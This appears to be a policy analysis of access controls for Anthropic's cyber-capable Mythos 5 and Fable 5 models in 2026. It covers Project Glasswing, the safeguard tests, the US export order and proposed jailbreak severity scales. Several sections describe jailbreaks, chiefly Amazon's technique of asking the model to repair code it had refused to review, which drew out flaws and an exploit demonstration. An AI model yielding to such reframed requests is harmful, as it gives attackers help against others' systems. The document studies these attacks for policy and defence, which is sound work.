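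The difference between the tiers was large. In one test, models tried to write exploits for flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser that lacked some of its usual protections. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4 percent of attempts. Opus 4.8, the model Fable 5 users get when their requests are flagged, did so in 8.8 percent.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services, to look for attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log any staff access to the data and not to train models on it. A foreign ministry that used the models to check its own systems would still have to leave a record of their weaknesses with an American company for 30 days.

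### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The eleven outside partners it named were the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, the nonprofit Linux Foundation, and Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

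The model had already found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, where automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times. For many flaws that nobody had repaired yet, Anthropic published only a hash of the details, which does not help an attacker. If Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can hash them and compare the results to confirm what it knew in April.

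Anthropic reported that by 22 May most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and gave fuller figures for these:

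| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

(The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a check because the maintainers had asked for them directly.)

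Nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, so the model was accurate enough to be very useful. But maintainers had patched only 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90 days for repairs had not run out and that it had probably missed some patches. Even so, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs. A programme that spends $100 million on running a model and $4 million on open-source organisations will probably find flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, although partners can also use the model to write patches.

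The expansion on 2 June added more providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It did not name the countries where the new partners were based.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It released Fable 5 a week later. In the launch announcement, Anthropic credited several months of work on the safeguards, which had presumably been almost finished on 2 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that in under three months the company had gone from treating such a model as too disruptive for any existing safeguards to selling a public version.

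### OpenAI's trusted access

*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot that OpenAI started in February 2026. In April, OpenAI began to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check. At the time, only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

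In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted to rely on objective criteria such as proof of identity. It was more selective with its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it released first to a limited group of vetted companies, organisations and researchers.

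By May there were three levels, set out in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026):

| Level | Who it is for | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General work, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Review code, analyse malicious software, check that patches work |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised penetration testing and red-teaming |

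OpenAI illustrates the access levels with a publicly known flaw. The ordinary model refuses to write an exploit for it. With trusted access, the model writes one that works on a test server but refuses to use it on a live website, which GPT-5.5-Cyber will do. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be better at hacking, so like Mythos 5 it differs from the public version chiefly in which requests it refuses.

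In the published example, nothing in the request shows that the user owns the website, so protection has to come from account checks, monitoring, and limits on what the user may work on. Proof of identity doesn't show whose network the user plans to test. From 1 June, OpenAI also required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins, because anyone who stole an account would gain the defender's access.

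### Tests of the safeguards before launch

Anthropic wanted Fable 5's safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and did not expect them to be perfect. Its system card reports several tests:

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, and later some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
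| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more looking for a universal one | A working exploit for a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
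| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5 percent of short tasks completed, against 57 percent on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

Most of the 1,000 hours Anthropic cited at launch were spent on a different model with a slightly different filter. Bounty participants also could not fully automate their attacks or go back a step after a block, as a real attacker might. Anthropic acknowledges these limits in the system card.

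The British result deserves more weight than the bounties. A hundred thousand attempts by people competing for a reward show that casual attackers will probably fail. A hostile intelligence service is more like UK AISI, whose specialists had practised on other models and made progress within hours. The institute cautioned that its results were interim and that the time it took did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. It was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

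Long records of failed attacks can also become outdated quickly. CNAS recounts that in January 2026, Anthropic's defences had withstood 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. UK AISI developed its new method the next month, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

A safeguard that lasts a few days can still be useful on a remote service, because the company can notice the attack and update the classifier for every user at once. Anthropic updated its classifier in June after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the stricter version also flagged more ordinary programming work.

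### Should defenders go first?

The case for giving defenders early access is that their repairs last. Once Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, attackers can't use it against an updated browser, whatever model they later get. The repair also protects people in countries whose governments and companies could never have joined Glasswing. In this respect, the programme shares a defensive benefit across borders while keeping the offensive capability on a few companies' servers. Willison, who was not a trusted partner, thought that extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

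The benefit reaches only users of the software the partners check. A tax office in Nairobi may run Linux, which Glasswing covers, and a payments system that a local company wrote for it. Nobody in the programme has a reason to scan the payments system. When models with similar capabilities become widely available, attackers can scan it, and the tax office will have had no head start in fixing its flaws. Open-source maintainers in any country could apply to Anthropic for access, but that doesn't help secure private code.

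Anthropic's choice of partners also favoured large American organisations. All eleven named outside partners have their headquarters in the United States, and some sell security products that compete with those of firms that were not invited. Starting with large companies makes practical sense, since a single repair by Microsoft or Apple protects an enormous number of people. But a foreign rival could fairly complain that the same reasoning will always put the biggest companies first. Anthropic expanded the programme in consultation with the US government, so access for foreign organisations also depended partly on Washington.

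OpenAI's system is fairer to a small security firm in a country that Glasswing left out, as long as the firm can pass the checks. It also gives more people a chance to misuse the model. A company with 50 partners can call each one about a suspicious request, but with thousands of individuals it has to rely mostly on software, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

Every extra partner also makes a leak more likely. Before the programme began, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement of Mythos, but not the model, through a badly configured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. A thief who steals a partner's login can use the model until somebody notices, but doesn't get the weights.

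A leak of the results could do more lasting damage. By Anthropic's figures, about 455 serious open-source flaws that it had reported were still not visibly patched on 22 May, and it had not yet reported another 827 confirmed ones. A thief who got the details of these flaws would not need access to Mythos to find them.

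## The US order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic gave users different tiers of access according to how far it trusted them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department in effect ordered it to screen users by nationality as well. Anthropic could not do this at short notice, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before intervened to limit the release of a leading AI model.

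Anthropic and the US government had been losing trust in each other for months and were already disputing how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic then gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to get Mythos. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Even so, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

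### From a phone call to an order

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the date several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 that week, found a way around its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

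Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration talked to Anthropic for hours early that day but failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was.

The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

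### Why Americans lost access too

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer on a work visa who had helped build Fable 5 could lose the right to use it.

Anthropic already blocked users in China by location. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, and a bank card shows where somebody has an account, but neither shows nationality. This information would not distinguish a British student in Boston from her American flatmate. A laboratory with 45 foreign guests can check their papers one by one, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and the order took effect immediately.

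Even a passport check at login would not have been enough, because much of the traffic comes from other programs. Suppose a software company in Ohio uses a tool that sends all new code to Fable 5 overnight. An Indian engineer on a work visa saves a file, the tool submits it through the company's account, and he reads the model's comments in the morning. Anthropic sees only an American customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warns that such indirect use can also be a deemed export. It advises companies to trace every internal tool, autonomous agent and sales platform that might call the two models, to find out which foreign employees or contractors could reach them that way, and to check for software that switches to the newest model automatically.

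### What Amazon had found

As Moussouris had described, the finding was that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but repaired the code when asked. The model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the Amazon researchers got most of the review it had just refused to give, and in one case a demonstration of how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic repeated the work on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos-class models.

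Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers had used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and an easy test can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. The comparison doesn't show whether the same request would make Fable 5 find a hard flaw in code nobody had examined before, which was the more worrying question. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, gave a partial answer in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. He also said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a complete attack that ran by itself.

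Moussouris went further, arguing in the Luta Security piece that the researchers had not bypassed anything, because they had made a defensive request and got a defensive answer. In her view the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and trying would only make the model worse at defence. She proposed T-shirts with the request on the front and "this shirt is a munition" on the back. Kahn (2026) explains in *'Fix this code'* that the joke refers to the cryptographer Adam Back, who in 1995 printed three lines of encryption code on a shirt and encouraged people to wear it across the American border.

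Anthropic had asked for her opinion, which was the only outside one from someone who had read the report. She sits on a Commerce Department technical committee and had helped negotiate the 2017 exemptions for repair. But according to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that consulting her may have made matters worse, because officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

### The government's reasons

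David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave its account on 13 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei had declined. According to Sacks, the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic patched the flaw. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss a way of operating such a weapon as minor.

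A source close to Anthropic denied the refusal in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said the first call included no details, only a demand to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Both versions could be partly true, because Anthropic told officials it thought the finding was trivial, and that would have sounded like a refusal to an official who thought it was serious.

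The government's case doesn't depend on the particular flaws in Amazon's report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and without the safeguards it wrote a working Firefox exploit in 88 percent of attempts. If a plain request could get through the filter in the first week, officials had reason to wonder what a more sophisticated request could obtain. Weaker models might give the same answer to the same request, but they had much less capability for their filters to hold back. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they had not passed the bar that Mythos set.

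The warning was also credible because it came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the government acted. No fix was available on Friday, June 12. Anthropic trained its improved filter only after the shutdown, and as far as officials knew that Friday, an attacker might have needed only a weekend.

Running Amazon's requests on a few rival models would probably have taken a day or two and would have shown both sides what they were arguing about. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they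 were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see how its assessment supported an emergency order.

The White House may have had another motive for the order. A leaky filter on Fable 5 is no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted partners, who already had that model without its cybersecurity filters. But a person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and unauthorised outsiders had reached the restricted model in April. The suspicion of Chinese access would explain why the order covered both models and why Lutnick cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* includes Anthropic's reply that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations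 about the jailbreak, so if that was the real concern, Anthropic spent the weekend trying to answer a different accusation.

### The defenders' objections

By 15 June, 54 security professionals had signed an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, according to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026). The number of signatories soon rose to about 100. Stamos organised the letter, and those who signed included the head of the security company Sophos and the chief information security officer of Zoom. They asked the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process in future. They wrote that Mythos-class models were very good at finding flaws, but not uniquely good, and that taking them away hurt defenders while adversaries kept their own tools.

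Apart from Moussouris, the signatories had not read Amazon's report. They knew well what any code-repair request can do and judged the order by that, but they could not say whether the report contained anything worse. Danny Jenkins, who took the same side and runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to build working ransomware in a demonstration. That shows that singling out Fable 5 made little sense, but not that leaving all these models unrestricted is safe.

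In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, former Defense Department strategist Matthew Ferren focused on lost time. The administration's own plan had been to let Americans repair as much software as possible before rivals had comparable models, and he cited estimates that China's best models were three to eight months behind. He wanted as many defenders as possible to have the tools, even if some attackers got them too. He also thought allies would not rely on American models that Washington might switch off without warning. Canada's prime minister was reportedly already telling other leaders the same thing.

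Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days. Defenders would have lost a fifth of a three-month lead, or about 7 percent of an eight-month lead. The real loss was probably smaller, because other capable models stayed available and maintainers were already struggling to keep up with reported flaws. Nobody has shown that a particular attack succeeded because a defender lacked Fable 5 in June, or that the order stopped one.

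### Does answering a question export the model?

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department has sent many of these letters to chip makers, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

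Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. The first lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This second power restricts items by purpose and recipient, and it targets a short list of countries. Lutnick used it to bar foreign nationals regardless of their country or purpose, which would include a Canadian nurse asking Fable 5 about her tax return.

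The harder legal question is whether using a model remotely amounts to receiving it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely on someone else's server is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions for years. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS did not yet have that power.

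Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument from the deemed-export rule itself. Since 2016, a release has had to reveal the technology, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the weights, design or code. The government could reply that answers gradually reveal the model, because a developer can collect huge numbers of them and train its own model on them. Anthropic has often accused Chinese companies of this practice, known as distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can also work backwards from that, with effort, to something like source code.

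The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another route, treating each answer from a model as the controlled item. An explanation of how to exploit a flaw, for instance, could count as technology for developing intrusion software. This would fit the government's concern much better than a ban on the whole model. The 2017 exemption would also apply, so an answer would be free of controls when it went to somebody responsible for repairing the flaw. Lutnick's letter instead named only the two models.

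Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" and pointed to old rulings that protect published code as speech. Those rulings, *Bernstein* and *Junger*, help Anthropic less than they might appear to, because they concerned source code that its authors wanted to publish, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5's code and weights secret. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, so the court had little time to rule on these questions.

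### A list of names, then a new filter

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the first weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. According to sources quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), clashing personalities and the speed of the technology had led the government to use a blunt measure. By 18 June the two sides were reportedly working on a deal that included a joint method for judging future jailbreaks.

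Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, in a second letter that dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for recipients on an attached list, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and institutions, including many of the largest, according to a Reuters report in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed under the ban for another four days.

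The letter also allowed foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic to use Mythos 5. Access had depended on nationality under the first order, issued on 12 June, but two weeks later it depended on a person's employer. The approved organisations resembled the "Trusted Entities" that the Deemed Export Advisory Committee had proposed in 2007, except that those would have had to earn their status through training and audits. Lutnick wrote only that appropriate safeguards were in place.

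On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, ending the licence requirement for all recipients, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. At first, Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed the other partners in Project Glasswing.

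The technical part of the settlement was a retrained classifier. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique and does not show how well the classifier handles requests nobody has tried yet. Anthropic also admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, but does not say how many more.

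Moussouris had predicted this trade-off. Anthropic could block the behaviour after all, but only by hindering more people who were repairing their own code. Attackers probably didn't lose much, because blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration.

The government gained more from Anthropic's other commitments:

- For models that push the limits in areas relevant to national security, designated officials get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both.
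- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and send its reports on threats before it publishes them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had been doing some of this for nearly two years. Early access to safeguards matters most because it lets officials look for the next "fix this code" before the public can.

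### The order as a dividing line

The order fails all three conditions for separating defensive capabilities from offensive ones. Anthropic had tried to separate them by selling one model with filters and lending out another without them. The order barred foreign nationals from both, so they also lost the use of Fable 5 for unrelated tasks such as translation and homework.

The researchers needed only a few manual steps to turn a repair into a script that tests it. A foreign attacker could have taken the same steps with Kimi K2.7, which no American licence covers. The order did not apply to American attackers, but they also lost access to Anthropic's models because the company had to shut out everyone.

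The order's most visible failure was in checking who it covered. It barred users by nationality, which Anthropic, the only party able to enforce the order, could not see. The list of 26 June was much easier to check. Anthropic could restore a hundred named accounts in a few days, and an official could confirm that it had restored no others.

The order looks more reasonable as an emergency measure. It took both models off the market within five hours and put the government in a strong position to ask for changes. Sacks had said from the start that the restriction should end when the flaw was patched, and it roughly did. But the order didn't need to single out foreigners, because temporarily suspending Fable 5 for everyone would have had the same practical effect. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. No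 such process existed, so officials used the export rules, which only let them act against foreigners.

### Scoring the finding

Much of the dispute was about how bad the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no common way of measuring it. Two proposals for one appeared within days of each other. In the draft that Anthropic worked on with its Glasswing partners, four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one before. CNAS proposed that the government should rate jailbreaks along four axes of its own. Applied to what Moussouris and Anthropic have disclosed of the Amazon finding, the two scales give roughly these results:

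| Scale | Axis | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Anthropic | Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | Moderate: several flaws in several programs, but one kind of task |
| Anthropic | Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Low to moderate: a simple request, then several steps by hand |
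| Anthropic | Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | High: anybody might type it, and the press had printed it by 15 June |
| CNAS | Universality | Whether it works for one request, for many in a field, or across fields | Moderate: a range of requests within one field |
| CNAS | Depth | Whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or long autonomous work | Low to moderate: people had to connect the steps |
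| CNAS | Unlocks | How dangerous the released material is | Low: other models already provide it |
| CNAS | Diffusion | How many people can obtain or repeat it | High |

On Anthropic's scale, if the capability gain in the first row is zero, scoring stops and the finding is level 0, however easy it is to copy. CNAS has no such rule and gives no formula for combining its ratings, so an official could still worry about the high diffusion score. But CNAS also lists possible responses, ranging from patching the flaw, through checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. A jailbreak that unlocks little of value would call for a response near the patching end of that range.

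Anthropic's own scale scores the incident at zero, which is convenient for Anthropic. Amazon, which reported the flaw, was also among the partners helping to draft the scale. Discounting capabilities that are already available elsewhere is still sensible, since nobody is safer if one model withholds what ten others provide. The weakness is that the baseline rises as capabilities spread. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it before anyone else could would have been serious then, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Similarly, when a careless company releases a strong model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models score as less severe. The abandoned export control on model weights had a floating limit with the same defect.

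The government could also have disputed the zero. Anthropic had measured the gain on the flaws in the report, but officials were afraid of flaws that were not in it. The draft allows assessors to raise a level by judgement, for instance when no early fix is possible, and Moussouris herself had said that this behaviour could not be fixed. With a scale, the two sides would have seen that they disagreed about one number, but they would still have needed someone they both trusted to measure it. CNAS proposed giving this job to CAISI and the NSA, through a standing process in which they would take in the report, reproduce the attack, try it on models from across the industry, and only then decide how to respond.

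### The scales since June

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in the model. Reports are unpaid, but anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement and may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* contrasts this channel with Anthropic's much more closed programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and attributes the difference to outside pressure after the June order rather than to the severity of the risks.

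An independent test in July supported Anthropic's claims for its safeguards. The research group FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to defeat the safeguards on either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, but the testers did not break those on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test came after the retraining, so it doesn't settle how good the original filter was, but it does suggest that an official who wanted to reduce the total help available to attackers should have started with other companies.

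On 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, proposed an industry-wide system for rating jailbreaks. It is modelled on CVSS, which security teams have long used to score software flaws and decide which to fix first. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope, and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria are close to Anthropic's.

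An industry scale can't bind the government, so an official who hears about a jailbreak will be able to ask for its score but won't have to wait for the answer before sending another is-informed letter the next day. Kessler told the House committee in July that such a letter doesn't need the review by other departments that a licence application gets, and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

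## Access for allies and the spread of open-weight models, July to December 2026

When the Commerce Department withdrew its June order, it ended the special licence requirement for Claude Mythos 5, the version of Anthropic's model with fewer safeguards. Foreign governments still needed approval from Anthropic, which chose the model's users in consultation with Washington, and the department kept the power to withdraw access, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out on 2 July.

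Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was already testing Mythos Preview, the first model in the series, by April, when most other users were American agencies, companies and banks. By early June, some British financial institutions also had access, according to The Next Web.

### The argument around the NATO summit

Other allies wanted the same treatment. On 16 June, four days after the order, leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, which G7 countries would use to build stronger defences against rivals such as China. Three diplomats described the plan in a Reuters report carried by Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

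The dispute was still going on when NATO met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, described allies frustrated by weeks of American reversals over access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that allies could have every capability their adversaries had if they moved first, which would require early access to the models.

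The summit was a poor place to settle the matter. An official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cybersecurity only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on. The State Department's cyber bureau sent nobody because it was reorganising. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

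The Trump administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models while criticising Europe for lacking a strong AI industry of its own, according to Axios. The German defence company Helsing and the French AI company Mistral had already formed an alliance to develop military AI, which may reduce Europe's dependence in the long run. But the alliance did not help anyone who needed to scan a power company's software in July 2026.

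Countries outside NATO and the G7 had less to bargain with. Kenya and Singapore belong to the international network of AI safety institutes but to neither of those groups, so the "trusted partners" plan offered them nothing directly. Companies and open-source maintainers there could still apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for access. A government that wanted a capable model without needing an American company's permission had to use one with open weights.

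### ENISA's three months

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited through the summer for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic and the European Commission, the EU's executive, met four or five times after the company announced Mythos in April. The talks stalled, and in late May Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press their case, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had also turned down a meeting with ENISA and members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU would ensure it got Mythos, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

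At the end of May Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the offer on 1 June. The two sides then had to agree on terms, and three subjects came up:

- how to guarantee secure access on the European side, according to Agence Europe;
- how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model, according to the Financial Times, which heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* cites;
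- how much ENISA would be allowed to do with the model, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

Anthropic keeps traffic on Mythos for 30 days, which is awkward for any government that uses someone else's model to defend itself. An agency worried about foreign spies would want to know exactly who could read that traffic.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic but did not describe the terms. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026), so it could compare the two companies' models.

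Gouin-Peyrot's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA is assessing the models' cyber risks. Nieuws.nl adds that the agency is testing how well Mythos finds vulnerabilities. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) places the work under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns models that pose a systemic risk. The Commission can use such tests to judge how dangerous Mythos is, but they will lead to repairs in European software only if ENISA also runs the model on real systems and passes on what it finds.

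By the time ENISA got the model, it was no longer the newest. On 1 September Anthropic had released version 5.1, which improved on it in cybersecurity and biology, but reserved the Mythos form of 5.1 for verified organisations, which did not yet include ENISA.

The reports attribute most of the summer's delay to negotiations between Anthropic and the EU, which no export rule required. The American order was in force for only 18 of the 93 days between 9 June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its first partners, and Regnier's announcement. The US government may have caused some of the remaining delay, because after lifting the order it was still discussing with Anthropic which foreign partners should get the model back.

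### How far behind the open models are

A restriction on Mythos protects people only until somebody releases a model with the same skills and no restrictions, most likely an open-weight one. How much any restriction helps therefore depends on how many months closed models are ahead of open-weight ones.

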